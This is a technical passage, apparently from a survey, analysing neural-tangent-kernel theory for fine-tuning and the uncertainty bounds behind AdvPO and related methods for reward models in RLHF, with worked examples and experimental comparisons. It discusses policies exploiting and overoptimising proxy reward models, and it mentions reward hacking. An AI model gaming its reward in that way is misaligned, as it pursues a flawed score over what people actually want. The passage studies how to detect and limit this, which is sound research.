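This function isn't symmetric. Suppose two inputs have gradients $(3,1)$ and $(1,-3)$. Their ordinary inner product is zero, so a gradient descent step on one input leaves the output at the other unchanged to first order. When one gradient is replaced by its signs, the kernel is 2 in one order and $-2$ in the other, so raising the output at the second input also raises it at the first, but raising it at the first lowers it at the second.

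Because this kernel isn't symmetric, it can't serve as a covariance in the posterior variance or the elliptical formula. The usual formula with ordinary gradients still measures how well the data cover each direction, but it no longer describes how a network trained with Adam generalises. In the prompted experiments, Adam and stochastic gradient descent gave results within 4 percentage points of each other. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two methods make the same errors on individual inputs. Malladi and colleagues also cite work by Littwin and Yang, who found that Adam does not always have a kernel description, for example late in training with large batches.

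### Keeping a model close to its pretrained weights

A developer can try to force fine-tuning to stay in the kernel regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, where $\theta_0$ is now the pretrained weights, and apply it only when it doesn't work against reducing the loss.

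Let $E$ be the length of the vector of errors on the training data before fine-tuning. Suppose that, near $\theta_0$, the vector of outputs changes by at most $B_0$ per unit of movement in the weights, and its gradient by at most $B_1$. For squared loss and a constant penalty, they prove that

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le 2B_0E\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

The training error never rises above $E$, so the gradient of the loss never exceeds $2B_0E$, while the penalty pulls back with a force proportional to the distance. Without a penalty the bound grows in proportion to $t$. With one it never exceeds $2B_0E/\lambda$. From this they derive a bound on the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and the linearised model on the training data:

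$$2B_0^2E\Big(\frac{4B_1E}{\lambda}+1\Big)\Big(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\Big).$$

Unlike the bound on the weights, this one grows without limit as training continues. The true distance can't exceed $2E$, because neither model's training error rises above its starting value. With $B_0=E=\lambda=1$ and $B_1=0.1$, the bound passes 2 after about 1.5 units of time and gives no information from then on, so the theorem constrains the distance early in training but not for the final model. The $+1$ also keeps the bound from falling to zero when the network is exactly linear.

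The experiments used RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small low-rank additions to some of the weight matrices. Malladi and colleagues had shown that, in the kernel regime, LoRA with a high enough rank leaves the NTK nearly unchanged. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and AdamW, a variant of Adam, neither of which their theorems cover. On SST-2 they obtained:

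| Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance moved by the weights | Distance from the linearised outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A moderate penalty improves accuracy slightly and greatly reduces how far the weights move, but it leaves the model further from its linearisation than no penalty does. Only strong penalties bring the model closer. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the strongest penalty reduced the gap between the model and its linearisation from 1.47 to 1.06 but also cut accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that stronger regularisation keeps fine-tuning closer to its linear approximation, which fits the results for no penalty and strong penalties better than those for moderate ones. Small weight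 changes are therefore poor evidence by themselves that the linear theory applies.

They also computed the kernel matrix of 32 training texts for several datasets and choices of layers. Its smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. The kernel matrix can therefore be barely positive definite even for a small sample of real text, at least when the kernel includes only LoRA parameters.

### What carries over to a reward model

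The theorem of Malladi and colleagues doesn't cover a typical reward model, which has a randomly initialised head. They note that such a head can't meet their condition. If the new head gives the two responses in each comparison nearly equal rewards, the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss is always about $-1/2$, no matter how wide or well trained the underlying model is. Training the head alone first reduces this problem.

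The condition requires the derivative to vanish on every example, and label noise also prevents this, whatever the initialisation. Suppose the true rewards of two responses differ by 1, and the model already predicts this difference. The derivative is still $-0.27$ when the annotator prefers the better response, and $-0.73$ in the 27% of cases when the annotator prefers the worse one.

The head also affects how much the kernel moves. If the reward is $r=a^\top e(x,y)$, with $a$ the head's weights and $J$ the derivative of the embedding with respect to the earlier weights, the kernel between two responses is

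$$\Theta(z,z')=e(z)^\top e(z')+a^\top J(z)J(z')^\top a.$$

The second term is quadratic in $a$, so doubling the head's weights quadruples it. If the head starts at zero, the second term is zero at first, so the starting kernel is exactly the last-layer kernel, even if training later changes every layer. The earlier layers begin to learn only once training has made $a$ nonzero.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, split the kernel of language-model policies in the same way. The embeddings of different samples pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, so the last-layer term distinguished poorly between samples. During reinforcement learning, the output layer covered its total distance faster than the other layers did. These measurements concern policies, whose output layer is already pretrained,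 but they suggest that an analysis of a reward model should check the head's movement separately, because that movement changes the kernel for all the layers below.

The distance bound carries over better. Let $D$ be the greatest length of the difference between the gradients of two compared responses. Each of the $n$ comparisons then adds a term of length at most $D$ to the gradient of the total loss, because $\sigma(-g_i)$ is below 1. With the total loss and a constant penalty, the distance from the starting weights never exceeds $nD/\lambda$, however long training lasts. The penalty therefore stops the weights from growing without limit under the logistic loss. But if $\lambda$ stays the same while the dataset grows, the bound grows in proportion to $n$.

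Evidence on the effect of dataset size is limited. Malladi and colleagues' largest training set had 3,072 examples, 512 for each of TREC's six classes, while a reward model may train on tens of thousands of comparisons. Lee and colleagues found that networks trained from random weights moved further from their linearisations as the dataset grew. Good pretrained features may offset this by reducing the required change in the weights, as they seem to on the easier sentiment tasks. They may help less when rewards depend on correctness or subtle differences between responses.

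### The proved widths and a 7-billion-parameter model

LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and a hidden width of 4,096. The widths in the NeuralUCB proof apply to fully connected ReLU networks, but they give a sense of scale. With $\lambda_0=\lambda=1$ and all constants and logarithms left out, the width that ensures the true rewards are linear in the starting gradients is about $3\times10^{27}$ for 20,000 comparisons, which contain 40,000 responses. The stated width for the confidence ellipsoid is about $5\times10^{61}$ for 20,000 observations. The linearity condition includes a depth factor of $32^6$, about a billion, so a 32-layer network of width 4,096 would fail it even with a single response.

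These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so narrower networks may also have the required property. With $\lambda_0=1$, the first condition would require a width of roughly $10^{14}$ for the five-layer network that Lee and colleagues trained on 256 images, yet that network followed its linearisation closely at a width of 2,048.

The proof requires so much width partly because each entry of the $N\times N$ kernel matrix must be accurate enough even if all the errors reinforce one another. The combined effect of such errors grows as $N$, whereas that of independent errors would grow only as $\sqrt N$. The real errors aren't independent, but they may reinforce one another less than the proof allows for.

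A loose condition doesn't show that LLaMA-7B trains in the kernel regime either, so a developer needs to test this on their own reward model. They can compare the trained model's reward differences with those of its linearisation on responses outside the training set. They can also compute $u(x,y)$ from the gradients before and after training and see whether the same responses still rank as the most uncertain. A test of accuracy alone could miss a change in this ranking, which pessimistic optimisation uses to decide which responses to avoid.

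## The 2024 theorem for language-model reward models

Earlier methods for penalising uncertain rewards used ensembles, which required training several reward models and querying all of them while training the policy. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) proposed an error bar that needs only one reward model, and supported it with a theorem about infinitely wide networks. The proof combines the last-layer analysis behind Neural-LinUCB with a confidence bound for logistic regression. Their training method, AdvPO, uses the resulting ellipsoid to steer the policy away from unreliable rewards.

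### The theorem and the case for it

Write the fitted reward as $\hat r(x,y)=\hat a^\top e(x,y)$, where $\hat a$ is the trained head and $e(x,y)$ is the last-layer embedding. Suppose that the network is infinitely wide, that its NTK matrix is positive definite, and that it learns rewards through the Bradley-Terry model. According to the theorem, the true reward $r^*$ then satisfies, with probability $1-\delta$,

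$$|r^*(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)|\le b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M_D^{-1}e(x,y)}+\text{const},$$

$$M_D=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[e(x_i,y_i^+)e(x_i,y_i^+)^\top+e(x_i,y_i^-)e(x_i,y_i^-)^\top\Big].$$

The multiplier $b$ depends on the data and on $\delta$, but the theorem gives no value for $b$ or for the constant. Zhang and colleagues take the first term as the uncertainty. They drop the constant because it is the same for every response and so, they argue, doesn't affect comparisons between responses.

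The method's main advantage is that it requires little computation. It works on any reward model already trained. Once $M_D^{-1}$ is available, each response takes about $d^2$ multiplications, where $d$ is the embedding length. For LLaMA-7B, which Zhang and colleagues used, that is about 17 million, less than 1% of the work of processing one token.

Zhang and colleagues also argue for estimating uncertainty from the last layer. Pretraining on huge amounts of text gives the model embeddings that work for many tasks, but the head learns only from the preference data, so it is less reliable. They cite experiments in which retraining only the last layer on a small, clean dataset made a network much less dependent on misleading correlations. They also cite work in which a language model fine-tuned on noisy labels still did well once its head was refitted to correct labels.

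These experiments suggest that a good linear head often exists, which is useful evidence for the method. But they don't test the neural tangent kernel, and good average accuracy doesn't limit the error on a particular response. Zhang and colleagues support their kernel assumptions with the fine-tuning study by Malladi and colleagues, which had mixed results.

### How the proof works

The proof separates errors in the head from errors in the layers below. It begins with the decomposition that Xu and colleagues used for Neural-LinUCB,

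$$r^*(x,y)=a^{*\top}e(x,y)+\zeta(x,y),\qquad \zeta(x,y)=a_0^\top J_0(x,y)(w^*-w_0).$$

As before, $a^*$ is the target for the head, $a_0$ and $w_0$ are the starting weights of the head and the earlier layers, $J_0$ is the embedding's derivative, and $\zeta$ is the remainder that the head can't express. Zhang and colleagues use two lemmas from Xu and colleagues to bound $w^*-w_0$ and $J_0$, and the bound on $\zeta$ becomes the theorem's constant.

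The other part of the proof bounds the error in the head. Let $\mu_a(y)$ be the probability, under head $a$, that response $y$ wins its comparison, and define

$$G(a)=\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sum_{y\in\{y_i^+,\,y_i^-\}}\big[\mu_a(y)-\mu_{a^*}(y)\big]\,e(x_i,y).$$

The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is zero at its minimum, so the fitted probabilities and the recorded choices, both weighted by the embeddings, have the same sum. $G(\hat a)$ therefore equals the accumulated label noise, the difference between what annotators chose and what $a^*$ predicts.

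To turn this into a bound on the head, Zhang and colleagues use a result by Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, which covers linear models whose output passes through a fixed nonlinear function such as the sigmoid. It leads them to

$$\|\hat a-a^*\|_{M_D}^2\le\frac1{\kappa^2}\,\|G(\hat a)\|^2_{M_D^{-1}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of $\mu$ for heads within distance 1 of $a^*$. A large error in the head would have to change the predicted probabilities by a lot, and the label noise limits how far they can change. A second lemma from Li and colleagues bounds the noise, which gives $\|\hat a-a^*\|_{M_D}\le b$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives the theorem, as in linear regression.

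### From the ellipsoid to a policy

AdvPO trains the policy $\pi$ against the worst head in the ellipsoid. Leaving out the usual KL penalty, its objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\|a-\hat a\|_{M_D}\le b}\;a^\top g,\qquad g=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[e(x,y)]-\mathbb E[e(x,y_{\text{ref}})],$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference response, such as one that annotators preferred. The inner minimum has a closed form,

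$$\hat a^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top M_D^{-1}g},\qquad\text{at}\qquad a=\hat a-\frac{b\,M_D^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M_D^{-1}g}}.$$

If $M_D=\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, $b=1$ and $g=(0.3,\,0.4)$, the worst head is $\hat a-(0.007,\,0.997)$. Almost all of the correction falls on the second coordinate, where there are hardly any data. During training, this adjusted head computes the reward for each response, and it changes as the policy changes. A response whose second coordinate is negative gets a higher reward than it would under $\hat a$.

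Earlier methods subtract a separate penalty from each response's reward. AdvPO's penalty depends only on the average embedding, and the norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that AdvPO is less conservative. If a policy produces two responses equally often, and their embeddings differ from the reference by $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, then $g=0$ and AdvPO subtracts nothing. An error in the head would overrate one response by as much as it underrates the other, so the policy's average reward is still correct. But AdvPO also averages over prompts, so errors on different prompts can cancel in the same way even though individual users receive bad answers.

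According to Zhang and colleagues, reference responses keep the method from becoming too pessimistic, provided that their average true reward is positive. That condition is hard to interpret because comparisons never determine the absolute level of a reward. Zhu and colleagues give a better reason for subtracting a reference. In their example, two responses have embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so comparing them gives information only about the second coordinate. With a matrix built from differences, the uncertainty at $(1,1)$ grows without limit as the regulariser goes to zero, but the uncertainty relative to $(1,0)$ is at most 1. Their pessimistic algorithm, published in 2023, has the same closed form as AdvPO but a different matrix and a proved radius. They noted that it might not be directly usable with neural networks, and AdvPO's practical contribution is a version that can be used with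 them.

### New responses and the missing remainder

Xu and colleagues proved the decomposition for a fixed list of inputs and constructed $w^*$ from the true rewards on that list, but a policy generates responses that aren't on the list. Suppose the list has two responses with remainders 0.2 and $-0.1$, and the gradients $a_0^\top J_0$ are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The shortest solution is $w^*-w_0=(0.2,-0.1,0)$. For a new response with gradient $(0,0,1)$, the formula gives a remainder of 0, but the true remainder could be 3. Adding the response to the list would fix this, but would change $w^*$ and increase the bound on the length of $w^*-w_0$ from 0.22 to 3.01.

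The list could include every text up to a given length, since there are finitely many. But with LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the limit of 512 tokens that Zhang and colleagues used in one experiment, there are about $10^{2306}$ texts, and the theorem does not bound the norm of $w^*$ for such a list. The known fix is to assume that the part of the reward to be represented has a bounded RKHS norm under the NTK. One $w^*$ then works for every response, but no finite set of comparisons can confirm this assumption about human preferences.

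A larger problem is that $\zeta$ varies between responses, and the constant is only an upper limit on its size. Suppose $b=1$ and the constant is 1:

| Response | Elliptical uncertainty | Actual size of $\zeta$ | Largest possible error | Theorem's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both bounds are valid, and dropping the constant doesn't change which is larger. But A ranks as the safer response because its elliptical term is smaller, even though its error can be twice as large. AdvPO's worst-case head doesn't fix this, because changing the head doesn't change $\zeta$. AdvPO therefore doesn't penalize the policy for moving towards responses that the model overrates because of $\zeta$.

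Dropping the constant would be harmless if it were small compared with the differences in reward that matter. Xu and colleagues' proof bounds the remainder by

$$|\zeta|\le C\,d\,\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\;\|h-f\|_{H^{-1}},$$

where $h-f$ lists the gaps between the true and fitted rewards, $H$ is the NTK matrix and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The width doesn't appear, because in their scaling $J_0$ grows as $\sqrt m$ while the distance to $w^*$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$. In the earlier example of a thousand near-duplicate pairs, gaps of 1 and $-1$ gave a norm of about 447. With $d=4{,}096$, the bound is then about 1.8 million, even before multiplying by the other factors.

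The neural tangent kernel (NTK) isn't needed to prove that a constant bound on $\zeta$ exists. For any head $a^*$, we can define $\zeta$ as the part of the reward that $a^{*\top}e$ leaves unexplained, and $\zeta$ is then bounded if rewards and embeddings are. The NTK argument would be valuable if it showed that the constant is small, but it doesn't show this.

One fix is to use the gradients of all the layers as features, which moves $\zeta$ into the linear part of the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 20,000 comparisons, storing these gradients at two bytes per number would take about 280 terabytes, so a developer would have to recompute or compress them. The correction by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, described earlier, uses far fewer computing resources, but it can't distinguish two responses with the same embedding.

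### Pretrained starting weights

The proof bounds $J_0$ by assuming that all starting weights are independent standard Gaussian draws, but in a reward model only the new head starts out random. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument from fully connected networks to transformers by citing Yang's convergence theorem and the work of Malladi and colleagues, but neither covers a pretrained model with a random head.

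A developer can fix part of this by measurement. The vector $a_0^\top J_0(x,y)$ is the gradient of the starting reward with respect to the earlier weights, so computing it takes one backward pass per response. The developer can also use these gradients to check whether the actual model's kernel matrix is positive definite on a chosen list. But $w^*$ depends on the unknown true rewards, so the developer can't measure it, and the size of $\zeta$ stays unknown.

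The theorem is also unclear about which layers become infinitely wide. In Xu and colleagues' network, the last hidden layer keeps a fixed number of units while the others widen. In a transformer, the final embedding is as wide as the other layers. If the embedding widened too, the positive-definiteness result for the NNGP kernel implies that the head alone could fit the true rewards on any finite list, so the remainder could be zero on that list. The constant is necessary because real embeddings have limited length.

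### Embeddings learned from the same comparisons

The bound on the head assumes the embeddings are fixed before anyone labels the comparisons, but Zhang and colleagues compute $M_D$ from embeddings trained on those labels. Features fitted to random labels can make an interval far too narrow, as the coin-flip example in the linear case showed.

Neural-LinUCB avoids this problem. The embedding it adds to its matrix in round $s$ comes from a network trained only on earlier rounds, so it can't depend on the noise in round $s$. AdvPO doesn't have this protection because it recomputes every embedding with the final network.

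Splitting the data restores it. A developer can train the whole reward model on half the comparisons, then freeze the embeddings and use the other half to fit the head and build the matrix. The noise in the second half is then independent of the embeddings. But the embeddings learn from half as much data, and the elliptical uncertainty rises by about 41% in directions with plenty of data. The developer can instead keep the pretrained embeddings throughout, which uses all the comparisons for the head but may lower accuracy.

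Even with frozen embeddings, the two parts of the proof contradict each other. The bound on the head assumes that annotators choose according to $a^{*\top}e$ alone, while the decomposition assumes they respond to $a^{*\top}e+\zeta$. The remainder $\zeta$ therefore biases the fitted head, as it does in Neural-LinUCB, and more data may not shrink that bias. Xu and colleagues' confidence lemma subtracts the bias, but AdvPO's proof omits it.

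One can avoid the bias by redefining $a^*$ as the head that minimises the expected loss over the distribution of comparisons. The noise then averages to zero again when comparisons are random draws from that distribution. But the interval then describes only the best linear approximation to the true reward, and a policy can still exploit the gap between that approximation and the true reward.

The proof also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of an unpenalised loss. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, where the gradient generally isn't zero. Refitting the head on the frozen embeddings, with the penalty $\lambda$ that already appears in $M_D$, would fix this and would take little compute.

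### Comparisons measure differences

The matrix $M_D$ adds up individual embeddings, as if annotators had scored each response separately. But the probabilities within a comparison sum to 1, so the terms in $G$ combine into

$$G(a)=\sum_i\big[\sigma(a^\top\Delta_i)-\sigma(a^{*\top}\Delta_i)\big]\Delta_i,\qquad \Delta_i=e(x_i,y_i^+)-e(x_i,y_i^-).$$

Only the differences $\Delta_i$ affect the fit, so the appropriate matrix is $M_\Delta=\lambda I+\sum_i\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$.

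Suppose a dataset has 100 comparisons, each between a response with embedding $(1,1)$ and one with embedding $(1,-1)$, and let $\lambda=1$. Each pair adds $2I$ to $M_D$, so $M_D=201\,I$. The two embeddings differ by $(0,2)$ or $(0,-2)$, so $M_\Delta=\mathrm{diag}(1,401)$.

| Direction | Uncertainty from $M_D$ | Uncertainty from $M_\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0.07 | 0.05 |

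The comparisons give no information about the first coordinate, yet $M_D$ implies that it is well known. The example also violates the inequality in the proof. If $\hat a=a^*+(10,0)$, every predicted probability is correct and $G(\hat a)=0$. The squared error in the $M_D$-norm is $201\times100=20{,}100$, but the inequality requires it to be at most zero.

The error is harmless if all responses to a prompt have the same first coordinate, for example when that coordinate encodes the prompt's topic. The error then adds the same amount to each response's reward, so it can't change which response the policy is most likely to give. Using reference responses to the same prompts also removes it from $g$.

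The direction matters when the two responses in each training pair shared a property that the policy can change. Suppose the first coordinate is length in hundreds of words, and the annotators compared only responses of equal length. Their choices then give no evidence about whether longer answers are better. If the policy's embedding moves from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$, AdvPO penalizes the change by $0.07\,b$ instead of $b$. Subtracting a reference response doesn't help, because the reference is shorter. The direction also matters when someone compares rewards between prompts, for example to filter out all answers below a fixed score.

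These errors are bounded in only one direction. The uncertainty from $M_D$ can be at most $\sqrt2$ times the uncertainty from $M_\Delta$, but it can be smaller by any factor. The upper bound holds because, for any two vectors, the outer product of their difference is at most twice the sum of their own outer products.

Replacing $M_D$ with $M_\Delta$ requires only one subtraction per comparison, and the developer then evaluates uncertainty for the difference between a response and a reference. In bandit theory, *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) uses gradient differences at initialisation to prove a confidence ellipsoid for wide networks trained on comparisons. For feedback that rates one input at a time as good or bad, the paper uses the gradients of single inputs instead, so a matrix like $M_D$ would suit thumbs-up ratings better than preferences.

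*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) states such an ellipsoid with an explicit radius. Its matrix sums the outer products of the differences between the two gradients, and the main part of the radius is

$$\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\tilde d+2\log(1/\delta)},$$

where $\tilde d$ is an effective dimension and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the slope of the function that turns reward differences into probabilities. With $\tilde d=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 41 if all reward differences are close to zero, where the sigmoid's slope is 1/4. If differences can reach 5, the smallest slope is 0.0066 and the radius is about 1,550.

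Using full gradients at initialisation as features also removes the remainder $\zeta$ and the dependence on labels. But the result again requires very wide networks, so it has the same difficulties with pretrained models as the other bandit theorems. It also needs features with one number per parameter.

### The choice of b

The width of the theorem's interval depends on the multiplier $b$. Zhang and colleagues write that the best $\delta$ is hard to determine in advance, so they follow Xu and colleagues and tune $b$ instead. They try $b^2$ values of 1, 5, 10 and 15, so $b$ is at most 3.9. They choose the value that keeps the policy's average uncertainty stable late in training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts. Neither criterion measures how often the ellipsoid contains the true head, so the interval has no stated coverage.

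A best case shows roughly what these values could cover. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the embeddings are fixed, $\zeta$ is zero, and all reward differences are small, which gives each comparison its maximum weight of 1/4. Suppose also that the ellipsoid uses $M_\Delta$ and the data cover $k$ directions well. The squared error $\|\hat a-a^*\|^2_{M_\Delta}$ is then approximately four times the sum of $k$ squared standard normal variables.

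| Directions covered | Coverage with $b^2=1$ | Coverage with $b^2=15$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 95% |
| 2 | 12% | 85% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 56% |
| 10 | below 0.1% | 4% |

$b^2$ would have to be about 17,000 to cover all 4,096 directions of a LLaMA-7B embedding at once with 95% probability. Real embeddings probably vary mostly in far fewer directions, but the largest value tried is too small to cover even ten.

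In the same best case, $b^2=15$ gives a pointwise guarantee, a 95% interval for any single direction chosen in advance. Searching for high rewards with a policy requires a uniform guarantee, which holds for all directions at once.

A small $b$ may still produce the best policy, because an ellipsoid with full coverage could make the penalty so large that the policy learns nothing. Tuning $b$ is therefore sensible, but the theorem then supports at most the shape of the penalty, and that shape is also wrong if the matrix is $M_D$.

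A developer who wants coverage can estimate $b$ with the bootstrap, by refitting the head on many random resamples of the comparisons and taking the 95th percentile of the refitted heads' distances from the original fit. With frozen embeddings, this requires fitting a few hundred logistic regressions. The estimate accounts for label noise but not for $\zeta$, and it becomes unreliable when the embedding dimension is a sizeable fraction of the number of comparisons.

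### Assuming a linear reward outright

Zhu and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by assuming that the true reward is exactly linear in known, fixed embeddings. New responses then pose no special problem, there is no remainder, and neither the width of the network nor its starting weights matter. They use the matrix of differences, divided by the number of comparisons $n$ and called $\Sigma$ here, and prove that

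$$\|\hat a-a^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $B$ bounds the length of $a^*$, $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\gamma$, like $\kappa$ above, is a lower bound on the sigmoid's slope. Since $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the allowed rewards grow, the guarantee is strong only when annotators find most comparisons reasonably close.

They also turn the ellipsoid into a guarantee for the policy. With probability $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

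$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|\mathbb E[e(x,y^*)]-v\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $y^*$ is the best policy's response and $v$ is a reference vector. The data have to cover only the direction from the reference to the best policy, not every response that a policy might try. A matching lower bound shows that, on problems with good coverage, no method can improve on the dependence on $d$ and $n$ by more than a constant factor.

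| | Zhang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Embeddings after training | Fixed embeddings | Gradients at initialisation |
| Matrix | Single responses | Differences | Differences |
| Radius | Tuned | Proved, up to a constant | Proved |
| Assumption about the reward | Linear plus a bounded remainder | Exactly linear | Linear in the gradients |

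The linear assumption is strong and at best approximately true for a real reward model, but it is easier to test than the NTK assumptions. A developer can freeze the embeddings, fit a linear head and a more flexible one, and check how well each predicts new comparisons. If the flexible head does clearly better, the part of the reward that is not linear in the embeddings is too large to ignore. The experiments on last-layer retraining that Zhang and colleagues cite are more relevant to this assumption than to their own.

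Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, derive a similar penalty in a different way. They train the reward model to keep only the information in a response that helps predict preferences. In the resulting space, responses that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from those of the starting policy. They therefore penalise a response's Mahalanobis distance, an elliptical distance from the starting policy's average response, defined by the covariance of that policy's responses. They report a proof that this penalty is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in that space.

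The matrix in the Mahalanobis penalty measures how unusual a response is, while $M_\Delta$ measures how much the comparisons reveal about it. If the starting policy's answers vary greatly in length but annotators only compare answers of equal length, the Mahalanobis penalty on a long answer is small, even though the comparisons don't show whether longer answers are better.

### Preferences that no reward can describe

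All these ellipsoids depend on the assumption that the Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. No assignment of rewards can produce these frequencies under the model. If the dataset has equal numbers of each comparison, the fit gives all three responses the same reward. As the data grow, the ellipsoid shrinks around these equal rewards, so the model predicts 50% with very little estimated uncertainty when the true frequency is 67%.

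Random labeling mistakes also violate the Bradley-Terry model. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues mislabel 30% of the pairs at random. If each label flips with that probability, a response whose reward is higher by 3 wins 68% of its comparisons instead of 95%, and a Bradley-Terry fit to that pair estimates a difference of 0.76, however many labels it has. The fit still ranks the responses correctly, but an interval for the reward difference misses the true value. Adding an error rate to the model would fix this if the rate is known or can be estimated. There are also models of intransitive choice, but they don't give each response a single reward, so the policy needs a different objective.

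Systematic errors are harder to detect, because the choices may fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If annotators add 0.5 to their judgement of any answer that sounds confident, they choose exactly as they would if their true reward included that bonus. The fitted reward converges to the biased one, and no analysis of the comparisons alone can distinguish it from the true reward. A developer needs outside evidence, such as a sample of answers that experts have checked for correctness. Expert checking is expensive, and the sample has to include the kinds of answers that the trained policy writes, which may be rare in the original data.

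## Tests of uncertainty estimates on reward models

None of the proofs covers a language model whose embeddings come from the same comparisons that its error bars describe, so the case for such error bars depends on experiments. An experiment can ask four different questions about an uncertainty estimate:

- Ranking of errors: is the uncertainty larger where the reward model is further from the truth?
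- Calibration on held-out data: do the predicted probabilities and their bounds match how often annotators prefer each response?
- Coverage after optimisation: do the intervals still contain the true reward for the responses that a trained policy writes?
- Benefit to the policy: does using the uncertainty lead to better responses?

An uncertainty estimate can pass one test and fail another. If three responses have errors of 1, 2 and 3 and intervals of ±0.1, ±0.2 and ±0.3, the interval widths rank the errors perfectly, but no interval contains the true reward. An uncertainty penalty can also improve a policy just by keeping it near its starting point, even if every interval is wrong.

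Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the elliptical uncertainty used in AdvPO, and *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods. Two other papers used methods that do not need the theory of wide networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from errors on held-out data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) penalised responses whose internal features a second network failed to predict.

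| Study | Ranking of errors | Calibration on held-out data | Coverage after optimisation | Benefit to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Plots over training | No | No | Yes |
| *RewardUQ* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yu and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, in best-of-$n$ sampling |

None of these experimental results depends on the neural tangent kernel. Zhang and colleagues use it to justify their formula, but they tested the formula directly, so their results would stand even if the theorem were false.

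### Ensembles before 2024

The ensemble methods that preceded AdvPO scored each response by the average of the members' rewards minus a multiple of the rewards' variance. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, as one would expect if the members make the same mistakes.

To save compute, later ensembles shared one language model and varied only a small head or a set of LoRA adapters. Other methods replaced the ensemble with a Laplace approximation over the head or the adapters. According to *RewardUQ*, most studies adopted a single method and judged it by its performance in an application, so they gave little guidance on which uncertainty estimate was best.

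### AdvPO's uncertainty against a known reward

Zhang and colleagues repeated the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues on two datasets. Anthropic HH contains about 170,000 dialogues with an assistant, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and TL;DR contains pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. A 13-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, drawing each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Zhang and colleagues then mislabelled 30% of the pairs. The 7-billion-parameter proxy trained on these labels reached a validation accuracy of 69% on HH and 76% on TL;DR.

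They optimised a policy against the proxy for 1,500 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They removed the KL penalty to provoke the most severe overoptimisation. Every 10 steps they recorded the gold reward, the proxy reward and the uncertainty of the policy's responses.

On both datasets, the elliptical uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. The spread of three 3-billion-parameter reward models also rose with the gap on HH, but it did not increase steadily with the gap on TL;DR. Using five models instead of three didn't help. A Gaussian process on the same embeddings, with a squared-exponential kernel, did about as well as the elliptical formula on HH, but on TL;DR its uncertainty grew between steps 100 and 500, when the two rewards still agreed.

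These plots are weaker evidence about ranking than they may seem, because the gap and the uncertainty both grow as training moves the policy away from its starting point. Any measure of that movement, such as the KL divergence, would also correlate with the gap. Comparing responses from the same training step would show whether the uncertainty is higher for overrated ones. The flipped labels also shrink the proxy's reward differences, so without rescaling, part of the gap reflects a difference in units.

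When AdvPO replaced PPO, the gold reward stayed high and the average uncertainty stayed stable. The stable uncertainty was almost guaranteed, because AdvPO penalises uncertainty and Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty's multiplier partly to keep uncertainty stable.

### What the uncertainty contributed to the policy

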